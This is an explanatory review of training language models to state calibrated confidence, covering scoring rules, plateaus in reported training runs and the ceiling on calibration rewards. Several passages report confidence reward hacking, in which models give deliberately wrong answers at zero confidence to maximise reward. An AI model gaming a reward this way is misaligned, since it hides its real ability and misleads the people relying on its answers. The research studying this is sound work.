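# Plateaus in self-knowledge and calibration training for language models

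## Self-knowledge, calibration and how they are trained

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its self-knowledge is its ability to tell which questions or tasks it will get right. Researchers mostly study this through stated confidence. They ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is right, then compare the probabilities with the graded answers. A trustworthy probability would let a user decide when to accept an answer and when to check it, but models do not give trustworthy probabilities by default. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies per question from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of replies stated a confidence below 50%. The models gave high confidence to wrong answers too. Further training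 can make the stated probabilities more accurate, but in some training runs they improve quickly and then level off.

### Ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states its confidence in each answer. It gives 90% for five answers, four of which are right, and 50% for the other five, two of which are right.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. A model that is right on 80% of its 90%-confidence answers and 40% of its 50%-confidence answers is somewhat overconfident. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average confidence. The same model has some discrimination, because its 90%-confidence answers are right more often than its 50%-confidence answers.

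If a model gives the same ten answers, six of them right, and writes 60% beside each, its calibration is perfect. But its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to check, because it is the same for all of them. A model can reach this state by learning only its average accuracy.

Four terms put figures on the difference.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. For the model that writes 90% and 50%, the score is (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.21.

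Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. Here there are two groups of equal size, each off by ten points, so ECE is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.5 − 0.4| = 0.10. Real evaluations usually use ten groups, but some give each group an equal range of confidence and others an equal number of answers, so ECE figures from different papers are not strictly comparable.

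AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random right answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If four of five answers are right, it averages 0.16 when the model states 80% confidence for each, and 0.17 at either 70% or 90%. If the true probability is p and the model states c, the expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), and only the first term depends on what the model states. Using the absolute difference instead of the squared difference breaks this property.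 On the same five answers, the average absolute difference is 0.32 at 80% and 0.20 at 100%, so a model trained to reduce it would learn to claim certainty. ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, since a model that is right 60% of the time can get a perfect ECE by always writing 60%, without distinguishing the answers more likely to be right from the rest.

The table scores four ways of attaching confidence to the same ten answers.

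| What the model writes | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% beside every answer | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 60% beside every answer | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% beside five answers, 50% beside five | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 80% beside the same five, 40% beside the rest | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

Most of the fall in the Brier score, from 0.33 to 0.24, comes from matching confidence to average accuracy. Telling good answers from bad ones lowers the score by only another 0.04. A falling Brier score is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge and is best read alongside AUROC.

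In practice, too, one method can be better than another on one of these properties and worse on the other. On a set of multi-step reading questions, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36 for confidence read from token probabilities. A model trained with a Brier term in its reward had an AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.03. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a method that improves only one of the two measures can make the other worse.

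AUROC also has a weakness, because it measures how well confidence ranks answers by correctness but not what produces the ranking. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent (a model that acts over many steps) to state at each step how likely it was to finish its task. On recorded episodes from three text environments, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a predictor given only the step number and the length of the output reached between 0.79 and 0.86, and it did better than the trained confidence in one environment and far better in another. After Hathidara removed the influence of both factors, the trained confidence kept an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, so they did not account for all of the gain.

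### Reinforcement learning on a model's replies

In reinforcement learning, the trainer has a model write several replies to a question, which differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A program gives each reply a score, called the reward. The trainer then changes the model's weights slightly to make higher-scoring replies more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, and repeats the cycle with new questions. The scale varies widely. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system for mathematical reasoning, draws 16 replies to each of 512 questions per round. Hathidara's live agent made six attempts at each of four tasks per round, for 120 rounds.

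Most of the training runs on confidence use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, a reply's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of a comparison group, usually all attempts at the same question, including the reply itself. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Many versions also divide the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which affects the size of the change in probability but not its direction.

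Take a reward of 1 minus the squared error of the confidence, which Hathidara uses, and four replies to one question:

- right, with 90% confidence: reward 0.99, advantage +0.32
- right, with 50% confidence: reward 0.75, advantage +0.08
- wrong, with 50% confidence: reward 0.75, advantage +0.08
- wrong, with 90% confidence: reward 0.19, advantage −0.48

The average reward is 0.67, and the update mainly pushes the model away from the confident error. If all four replies are wrong, each with 90% confidence, every reward is 0.19 and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, although all four replies are badly overconfident. The same happens with four right replies at 90% confidence, because the method only compares the rewards of replies the model actually wrote with one another, not with the best reward possible.

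### Where the training signal comes from

The oldest approach uses supervised labels. The trainer works out how confident the model should have been and trains it to reproduce that confidence. Two papers from 2022 set the pattern. In one, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had a model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The labels therefore reflect the model's pass rate, the share of its repeated attempts at a question that are right. After training on trivia alone, the largest model separated the trivia questions it could usually answer from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86. On a story-completion task its AUROC was 0.61, which rose to 0.85 once the training data covered that task and others.

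Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write its confidence as text. They labelled each answer with the model's average accuracy on that type of arithmetic problem, rather than its accuracy on the individual question, so 10 × 10 could receive a low label because GPT-3 found most two-digit multiplications hard. After training on addition and subtraction, the model achieved a Brier score of 0.220 on questions with several valid answers, better than the 0.341 for a constant confidence. On multiplication and division it only matched the constant. Lin and colleagues considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled, but chose supervised labels because they were easier to use with OpenAI's tools.

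That other method relies on an outcome reward, which is computed from whether the answer was graded right or wrong. A reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong ignores confidence, so a lucky guess gets as much as a sound derivation. Adding a confidence score fixes this but can create another problem. Under a Brier score alone, a model can get the best possible score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and worked out which reward schemes rule it out. Giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty rules it out, but doubling the penalty makes it possible again. An honest attempt with a 25% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.25 − 2 × 0.1875 = −0.125, while a deliberate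 error at 0% confidence gets zero. Tan and colleagues also observed such hacking in training on practical datasets.

A consensus reward needs no grading because it is based on agreement among the model's own repeated judgments. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) used the share of eight judgments that matched the majority as its reward, and its runs levelled off late in training. Its measure of self-knowledge is narrower than the one above, since the model judges whether it can do a task, not whether a given answer is right.

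Finally, preference training takes two replies, one marked as better, and raises the probability of that reply relative to the other. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies this to long texts in which each claim has its own confidence level. The paper argues that when GRPO compares whole texts, differences in their claims outweigh differences in how well calibrated their confidence is. Its training pairs therefore make the same claims and differ only in the confidence levels.

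Few experiments compare these families under the same conditions. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained one small model in three ways on the same data. Supervised training raised average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 and cut ECE from 0.16 to 0.03, while GRPO and preference training both made confidence less reliable. However, they measured confidence from token probabilities, not from a number the model writes. Their result gives good reason to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to sharpen those probabilities too far, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of a reward that scores stated confidence directly.

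### What counts as a plateau

A plateau is a stretch of training in which a measure of self-knowledge stops improving by more than the measurement error. If the measure is a proportion near one half and the test has 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point gain between two checkpoints is indistinguishable from none. Small gains in AUROC can be equally hard to distinguish from noise. In Hathidara's live runs, a control rewarded only for writing its confidence in the correct format gained 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.051. A run trained with a calibration reward gained 0.072, with an interval from 0.026 to 0.112, and only this gain clearly exceeds the noise.

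The reward can also go flat while its components are still changing, because it is typically a sum whose parts can move in opposite directions. A model with 60% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.24 earns 0.36 under the accuracy-minus-Brier reward, as does a model with 56% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.20. If a run drifted from the first to the second, the reward would stay level while the model's confidence estimates improved and its answers got worse.

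Calibration error may plateau during training because it has already reached its minimum. In the table, the model that always writes 60% and the model that writes either 80% or 40% both have an ECE of zero. A run that moved a model from the constant to the two levels would have taught it something substantial, but its ECE would be zero both before and after.

Discrimination can stall while other measures appear to improve. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with a reward that combined correctness and the Brier score. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model kept using a handful of high confidence values and changed how often it used each one until its average confidence was roughly right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Discrimination is the closest of the three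 curves to self-knowledge, and a plateau in it is the most serious because adjusting the average confidence later cannot supply an ordering that the model never learned.

Several causes could produce a flat curve, and more than one may act in the same run:

- The score has a ceiling: even a perfectly calibrated model pays the p(1 − p) part of the Brier score on every question whose outcome it cannot foresee.
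- The model may hold no further information about which of its answers are right, so that no reward could draw out more.
- A consensus reward can approach its maximum once the model's judgments agree with each other, whether or not they are correct.
- Rewards from graded answers can lose force when replies to the same question earn nearly equal scores, or when the model almost never writes the confidence values that would have earned more.
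- The model's abilities or the mix of questions can change during training, so that confidence has to chase a moving target and a real gain leaves the curve level.

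## What training runs show about levelling off

Most papers on confidence training compare a model before and after training, so they don't show how it changed in between. Kale and Dhami, who developed the KnowRL method, tested their models every five iterations and reported that progress levelled off near the end. Their results are the fullest published record of progress during such training, but they support a weaker claim than a plateau.

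### How KnowRL works

KnowRL trains a model on tasks that the model invents for itself. Before training, Kale and Dhami collected 100 such tasks, 50 that the model had called feasible and 50 that it had called infeasible. The model attempted each feasible task three times, and graduate students checked the solutions. For the infeasible tasks, Kale and Dhami checked the model's explanation of why it could not do them. After this stage nobody grades anything. Each iteration runs as follows:

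1. The model reads three example tasks and proposes new ones that it believes it can do. Ten to fifteen repetitions give 50 to 60 tasks.
2. Filters remove near-duplicates, garbled text and tasks with giveaway words such as "video", which a text-only model easily recognises as out of reach.
3. The model judges each remaining task eight times as feasible or infeasible. The share of judgments on the majority side is the reward.
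4. Reinforcement learning updates the weights, and the whole cycle repeats with tasks that the model believes it cannot do.

Tasks on which the judgments agreed strongly can serve as examples in later iterations. A run of 30 iterations produces at most about 3,600 tasks and 29,000 judgments, which is a small amount of training. Damani and colleagues, who trained a model of similar size with graded answers, sampled 32 replies to each of 20,000 questions, or 640,000 in total.

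Kale and Dhami trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and gave each checkpoint two tests. In the first, the model generates 250 tasks that it calls feasible and 250 that it calls infeasible, then judges in a separate step whether each one is feasible. The score is how often this judgment matches the original label. The second test uses 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, a public dataset. Its score, F1, combines the share of questions placed in a category that actually belong there with the share of that category's questions that the model finds.

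| Iteration | Llama, own labels (%) | Qwen, own labels (%) | Llama, SelfAware F1 (%) | Qwen, SelfAware F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.56 | 39.22 | 56.12 | 62.17 |
| 5 | 36.78 | 43.19 | 58.01 | 64.88 |
| 10 | 39.32 | 45.78 | 58.65 | 65.94 |
| 15 | 41.11 | 46.71 | 61.76 | 67.22 |
| 20 | 42.13 | 46.77 | 62.34 | 67.89 |
| 25 | 43.12 | 48.01 | 63.11 | 68.23 |
| 30 | 42.99 | 48.29 | 63.10 | 68.29 |

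The paper highlights a 28% relative gain in accuracy. Llama's accuracy rose from 33.56% to 43.12% at its best, a gain of 9.6 percentage points. The 12% gain in F1 is also relative, and amounts to seven points.

Kale and Dhami offer two explanations for the levelling off at iterations 25 to 30. Either self-improvement without outside information has a natural limit, or the model needs a stronger training signal to go further. A better reward would help only in the second case. No experiment in the paper tests which explanation is right. Kale and Dhami are also more cautious in the limitations section than in their discussion of results. There they leave open whether the gains stop at all, because computing constraints ended the runs at 30 iterations.

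### How much of the curve is noise

With 500 tasks and a score near 43%, the standard error is √(0.43 × 0.57 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two checkpoints is larger, about 3.1 points, because both scores have sampling error. Llama's total gain of 9.4 points and Qwen's of 9.1 are each about three times that, so sampling error is unlikely to explain either gain.

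Between iterations 25 and 30, Llama lost 0.13 points and Qwen gained 0.28, with a 95% interval of about six points either way. These changes are consistent with a plateau or slow growth and, taken alone, even with a continued rise at the initial pace of three to four points per five iterations.

The true error may be smaller than this calculation suggests, because each score may average over more than 500 judgments. Percentages of exactly 500 tasks would be multiples of 0.2, but figures such as 33.56 and 42.99 are not. The curves are also too smooth for random errors of 2.2 points, which would shift the differences between neighbouring checkpoints by roughly three points. Llama's gains instead shrink at every step.

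If the true error is one point, the slowdown is fairly clear, because Llama gained 7.6 points in the first 15 iterations and 1.9 in the last 15, a difference of 2.3 standard errors. The other three series slowed similarly, gaining at least four times as much in the first half as in the second. But an error of one point is too large to distinguish no growth from slow growth. If a model were improving by half a point every five iterations, detecting a single step at two standard errors would take about 80,000 tasks per checkpoint. Training for longer would reduce that number. After another 30 iterations, the same growth would add up to three points, which about 2,200 tasks per checkpoint would be enough to detect.

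All of this concerns sampling error in the tests. Kale and Dhami report one curve per model, so their results don't show how much the curve would change if they repeated the training.

### What the two scores measure

Neither score compares the model's judgment with its own success rate. The first measures consistency, so a model could score 100% by consistently applying a mistaken idea of its abilities. In examples from iteration 25, Qwen called it feasible to program a solver for the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, and to write out every move from a difficult starting position. Neither the training nor the test checks whether Qwen can do this. Qwen called extracting social security numbers and card details from customer emails infeasible, which has more to do with what a model should refuse than with what it can do. Llama's infeasible example asks for irrefutable evidence of the exact cause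 of the Permian–Triassic extinction, which nobody could provide.

The consistency scores are also low in absolute terms: Llama finished at 43% and Qwen at 48%. The test has equal numbers of both kinds of task, so if the assessment is a choice between two verdicts, a model that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

SelfAware has an outside answer key, but it records whether a question can be answered in general, so a model may correctly recognise an obscure historical question as answerable and then get the answer wrong. F1 is also a weak measure on a balanced test like this one, because a model that called every question unanswerable would score 66.7% for that category. It would be right about half the questions and miss none of the unanswerable ones. If Kale and Dhami scored a single category, as is common with F1, Llama's final 63.1% is below that figure and Qwen's 68.3% is barely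 above it. Some of the rise could then come from the models using one label more often, without separating the questions any better.

A longer KnowRL run could show whether consistency and the recognition of unanswerable questions stop improving, but not where self-knowledge itself stops improving.

### Runs with graded answers

Rewards based on graded answers come closer to that question, but the published curves often show a different quantity. Damani and colleagues plotted the correctness and Brier parts of their reward over a single pass through their training questions. They describe both as rising smoothly and expect longer training on more varied data to improve calibration further. Their run shows no sign of a plateau. It also gives little information about discrimination over time, because the Brier part can rise when only the average confidence improves.

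The clearest plateau in discrimination among these runs is the flat AUROC that Wang and colleagues found with the same reward on Qwen3-8B. Unlike KnowRL's curve, which rose before levelling off, this one was flat throughout. Damani and colleagues' own run on Qwen3-8B also showed little improvement, with AUROC on reading questions rising from 0.53 to 0.58, while Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.54 to 0.69. The starting model therefore matters a great deal. Reinforcement learning did improve Qwen3-8B's discrimination after Wang and colleagues added a supervised stage that taught the model to use the whole confidence scale, so the flat curve was not a fixed limit for that model.

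A slow start can also look like a plateau. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, or with a method from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), gave relatively weak confidence estimates at step 40 but much better ones by step 80, so stopping at step 40 would have missed a large part of the improvement. A separate companion model learned to predict correctness from the replies of the model in training. After training on replies from only the first ten steps, it reached an AUROC of 0.868 and an ECE of 0.090 on the replies from step 40. The replies therefore contained useful evidence about correctness well before the trained model's stated confidence reflected it well.

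Several other papers track average confidence, which is easy to plot but doesn't measure discrimination. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics for 500 steps under a range of reward schemes. Schemes that penalised overconfidence more heavily corrected average confidence sooner, with one exception, but accuracy improved more slowly. Tan and colleagues suggest that these schemes favour low-confidence replies early on, which are less often right, so the model has fewer correct replies to learn from. Training the same model on the same questions for the same number of steps can therefore look finished under one reward and unfinished under another.

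Average confidence can also level off because it is approaching its maximum of 1, whether or not the model has learned anything about its errors. When *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* rewarded Qwen3-8B for correctness alone, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, leaving little room to rise further.

The average confidence of Hathidara's live agent moved in the opposite direction, falling over training from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the calibration reward. The success rate across steps was 0.057, so the agent was still overconfident when training stopped and its calibration had room to improve. Hathidara attributes much of the fall in ECE and Brier score to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Better evidence of discrimination comes from the 10% of early steps in which the agent was most confident. The success rate on these steps rose from 0.49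 to between 0.56 and 0.66, while the format-only control did not improve.

Longer training runs do not settle whether improvement levels off. *CALIBER* used 500 steps of calibration training on models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, several times the length of Hathidara's 120 rounds. But its comparison with other methods uses final scores, which cannot show whether the last hundred steps improved calibration.

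### Flat curves that disappeared on a second attempt

In some of Tan and colleagues' training runs on reading questions, average confidence settled near 0.1 partway through and barely moved for hundreds of steps, even though accuracy kept rising. This apparent plateau probably came from a simple misreading of the scale. The instructions asked for a confidence between 0 and 100, and the model seems to have used a scale of 0 to 10. In one reply, it explained that the answer came directly from one of the sources, answered correctly, and then gave a confidence of 10.

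Tan and colleagues repeated these runs from the same starting checkpoint, and the problem mostly did not recur. They attribute it to randomness in training and suggest that the low value took hold because it earned a higher expected reward. Higher reward cannot fully explain the problem, because one of the stuck runs rewarded only correctness, so stated confidence did not affect its reward. The repeats show that a curve can stay flat for hundreds of steps because of chance in a particular run. KnowRL has no repeat runs to rule this out for its own curves.

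Longer training can also reduce accuracy. Tan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that Kale and Dhami used, and its accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply within 300 steps under every reward scheme they tried. Runs on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, planned for 1,000 steps, collapsed too. Because this happened with all the rewards, Tan and colleagues suspect that the reinforcement learning algorithm is the cause. KnowRL uses a different algorithm and may not have this problem, but if a run continued past iteration 30, its performance could fall instead of levelling off.

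### A comparison from reasoning

Training on self-generated material also levels off in reasoning, where researchers have studied the cause more closely. In *EvoCoT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems that the models had repeatedly failed to solve. In each round, the model receives a problem with its correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to that answer. The method keeps the reasoning only if the model can use it to reach the correct answer. The model then practises on the same problems with more and more of the reasoning removed.

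Across six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.2% at the start and 52.2%, 53.5% and 52.9% after the first, second and third rounds. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 63.6% to 66.7% in two rounds, then slipped to 65.8% in the third. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method saturates after one or two rounds. Noise also complicates this result, because a single test accounts for all of the smaller model's third-round decline. The evidence is firmer for Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 80.5% to 73.3% on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. That drop is more than four standard errors.

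These are reasoning scores, and each round is a full stage of training, so the number of rounds does not indicate when self-knowledge should level off. The comparison is useful because Liu and colleagues investigated the cause of the levelling off. They examined the problems that remained unsolved in every round and found that about a tenth had wrong reference answers. On others, the model could not produce valid reasoning even when given the correct answer, so those problems supplied no usable training material. Kale and Dhami do not report a similar analysis of their last iterations, such as how many tasks still produced disagreement among the model's eight judgments.

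## The highest score a calibrated model can reach

A reward can stop rising because it has reached the highest value the questions allow. A few lines of algebra give that value for the reward that Damani and colleagues use.

### The reward and its maximum

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, writes an answer, analyses what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

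R = y − (q − y)²

A right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². At 80% confidence, those are 0.96 and −0.64. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is never negative, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is p². For example, a model that states 70% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.49. Over many answers, the average reward cannot exceed the mean of p². Once a model's confidence is close to p on every answer, the reward stops rising unless the answers themselves improve, so a plateau can mean that training has succeeded.

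Since p² grows with p, a calibrated model also scores highest on average by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues' proof shows that this depends on the penalty having an upper limit. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty for a confident error is unlimited. If it replaces the Brier term, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores higher on average than an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

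Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next one. The model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00, and its accuracy was zero. The model trained with the Brier term kept making real predictions, got 34.4% right and had a Brier score of 0.22. The logarithmic version did not collapse this way on reading questions.

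The same reward also follows from decisions about when to trust an answer. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is at least t. An accepted answer scores 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong, and a rejected answer scores zero, so accepting has a positive expected score only when p is above t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that averaging this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives exactly half the RLCR reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same formula from a slightly different scoring of abstentions. They had first tried stating a random threshold in each training question, but the threshold hardly affected the model's refusals. The ceiling of p² is therefore twice the benefit that honest confidence gives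 users, averaged over all thresholds.

### What makes up the Brier score

The average RLCR reward is accuracy minus the Brier score. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, and that *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies to language models' assessments of themselves, shows what the Brier score contains. It groups answers by stated confidence:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

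Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each group, whereas ECE uses the absolute gap. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it measures how much accuracy varies with confidence. Base uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that this is also the Brier score of a forecast that always states the average. Confidence has a better Brier score than that constant forecast only if resolution is larger than calibration error.

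*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the formula from a standard result about variance. The total variance of the outcomes, a(1 − a), is the sum of the variance between the groups and the variance within them. Informative confidence puts likely successes and likely failures into different groups, which moves variance from within the groups to between them. The variance left within the groups is the part that confidence does not explain.

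Substituting the decomposition into the reward gives a useful form:

Average reward = a² + resolution − calibration error

If a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of a set of questions and a 30% chance on the other half, its accuracy is 0.6 and its base uncertainty is 0.24. The table shows this model as it starts out overconfident, learns its average accuracy, and then learns to tell the two halves apart.

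| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every question | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 60% on every question | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 75% on the easier half, 45% on the harder half | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 90% on the easier half, 30% on the harder half | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The reward cannot rise above 0.45, the mean of 0.81 and 0.09. AUROC also stops well below 1, because the model misses some of the easier questions and gets some of the harder ones right. ECE rises from 0 to 0.15 as the model begins to distinguish the easier questions from the harder ones.

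Accuracy alone narrows the ceiling only to a range. At 60% accuracy, the ceiling is 0.36 if every answer has the same chance of being right, and 0.60 if every answer is either certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A reward curve that levels off at 0.36 has the same shape as one that levels off at 0.45, even though the model at 0.36 has learned only its average accuracy.

### The HotpotQA run

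Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the training data would include questions the model could not reliably answer. They then tested it on 1,000 questions that each included both paragraphs and six irrelevant ones.

The trained model had an accuracy of 62.1%, a Brier score of 0.21, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. A constant forecast of 62.1% would have had a Brier score of 0.621 × 0.379, or 0.235, so the model's score was better by about 0.025. An ECE of 0.03 suggests a squared calibration error of roughly 0.001, which puts resolution at about 0.026, or 11% of the base uncertainty of 0.235. The model has little calibration error left to remove, but its confidence is only modestly good at separating correct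 answers from wrong ones.

These figures are rough because the published Brier score has only two decimals. Any value from 0.205 to 0.215 would round to 0.21, so the advantage over the constant could be between 0.02 and 0.03. The reported 95% interval of ±0.01 on the Brier score adds more uncertainty.

Most of RLCR's improvement came from bringing the model's average confidence closer to its average accuracy. When the same starting model was trained for correctness alone, it reached nearly the same accuracy as with RLCR, but had a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. If it had stated its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, its Brier score would have fallen to about 0.23, so only a small part of RLCR's improvement required telling right answers from wrong ones.

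RLCR's average reward on the HotpotQA test was about 0.41, compared with 0.39 for the constant forecast and 0.62 for a model with full confidence in every right answer and none in any wrong one. RLCR had so little calibration error left that only higher accuracy or better discrimination could raise its reward much further. The scores don't show how much better its discrimination could have been.

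Another version of the training ended below what was possible. Damani and colleagues took the model trained for correctness and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and stated confidence. It finished with 62.0% accuracy, a Brier score of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.53, so its stated confidence was no more useful than giving every answer the same confidence. If its curve levelled off there, the ceiling could not have been the reason, because RLCR did better with the same base model and questions.

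A high calibration error is an even clearer sign that a run is below its ceiling. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on trivia with an RLCR-style reward. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. AUROC was around 0.70, much like RLCR's on HotpotQA, but ECE never fell below 0.12. Lowering every confidence by a fixed amount would have raised the reward. The paper notes that these runs were lightly tuned, so they are weak evidence about what the reward can achieve on trivia.

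Reward levels from different sets of questions are not comparable either. Damani and colleagues also tested the RLCR model on 500 questions prepared like the training set, with some of the necessary paragraphs missing. Accuracy fell to 44.4% and the average reward to about 0.25, but AUROC rose to 0.80 and the Brier score improved to 0.19. That Brier score was about 0.057 better than a constant forecast's, more than twice the model's advantage on the complete questions. A missing paragraph probably helps the model predict its own failures, because the gap is visible in the text. The model therefore had more self-knowledge on this test, even though its reward was lower.

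Other ways of producing confidence also combine good calibration with weak discrimination. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, after calibration, with agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE largely because it stayed near the average accuracy of 28%.

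A method can also have high resolution but poor calibration. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the method with the highest resolution, 0.064, had a calibration error of 0.07. The two nearly cancelled, so its Brier score was close to the constant forecast's 0.16. Rescaling the confidence afterwards could remove much of that calibration error, but it could not give a constant forecast any resolution.

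### The ceiling depends on what the predictor can see

The chance p depends on how much information and computation the predictor has. Damani and colleagues note that once the model has written its answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so its objective chance of being right is 1 or 0. The model can still be uncertain because it lacks information or cannot do enough computation to check. The ceiling of p² therefore applies to a predictor with a particular amount of both.

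Suppose a model gets one question right in 60% of its attempts. Half the time it picks a method that works 90% of the time, and otherwise it picks one that works 30% of the time. Before it starts, its best option is to state 60%, which gives an expected reward of 0.36. After it has finished, it can see which method it used and state 90% or 30%, which raises the highest expected reward to 0.45. A predictor that could check the answer perfectly would earn 0.60, the same as the model's accuracy.

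*CALIBER* builds this distinction into training. The model states one confidence before thinking and another after answering. The reward compares the first with the pass rate on the question and the second with the grade of that particular answer. Both parts of the reward are 1 minus a squared error, but the highest average score the model can reach differs between them. In the example, a confidence of 60% before thinking would score close to 1 because it nearly matches the pass rate. The later confidence is based on more information but would average at most 0.85, because it is scored against a single outcome.

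Repeated attempts give an estimate of the ceiling for confidence based on the question alone. If a model has a chance p of solving a question, p² is the chance that two independent attempts both succeed. The mean of p² is therefore the share of pairs of attempts at the same question in which both are right. A model may still fall short of this ceiling because it cannot work out its pass rate from the question. This calculation has no equivalent for confidence stated after an answer, because repeating the attempt produces a different answer.

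Missing information can limit accuracy as well as confidence. Puri, Damani and colleagues (*Reaching Beyond the Mode*, 2026) removed at least one necessary paragraph from every HotpotQA question. They then trained Qwen3-8B in several ways, including one in which the model gave three candidate answers with a confidence for each. No version's top answer was right more than 19% of the time.

Some evidence also suggests that computation matters. When Damani and colleagues told their trained HotpotQA model to skip the written analysis of its uncertainty, accuracy hardly changed, but the Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.23 and ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Part of the decline may come from the unfamiliar format, since the model had always written an analysis in training.

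In a second experiment that avoids that problem, Damani and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict correctness from the model's replies. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better when the replies included an analysis of uncertainty, but 7-billion-parameter classifiers did about equally well with or without one. The larger classifiers could apparently infer the useful information in the analysis from the solution alone.

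### Errors in the measurements

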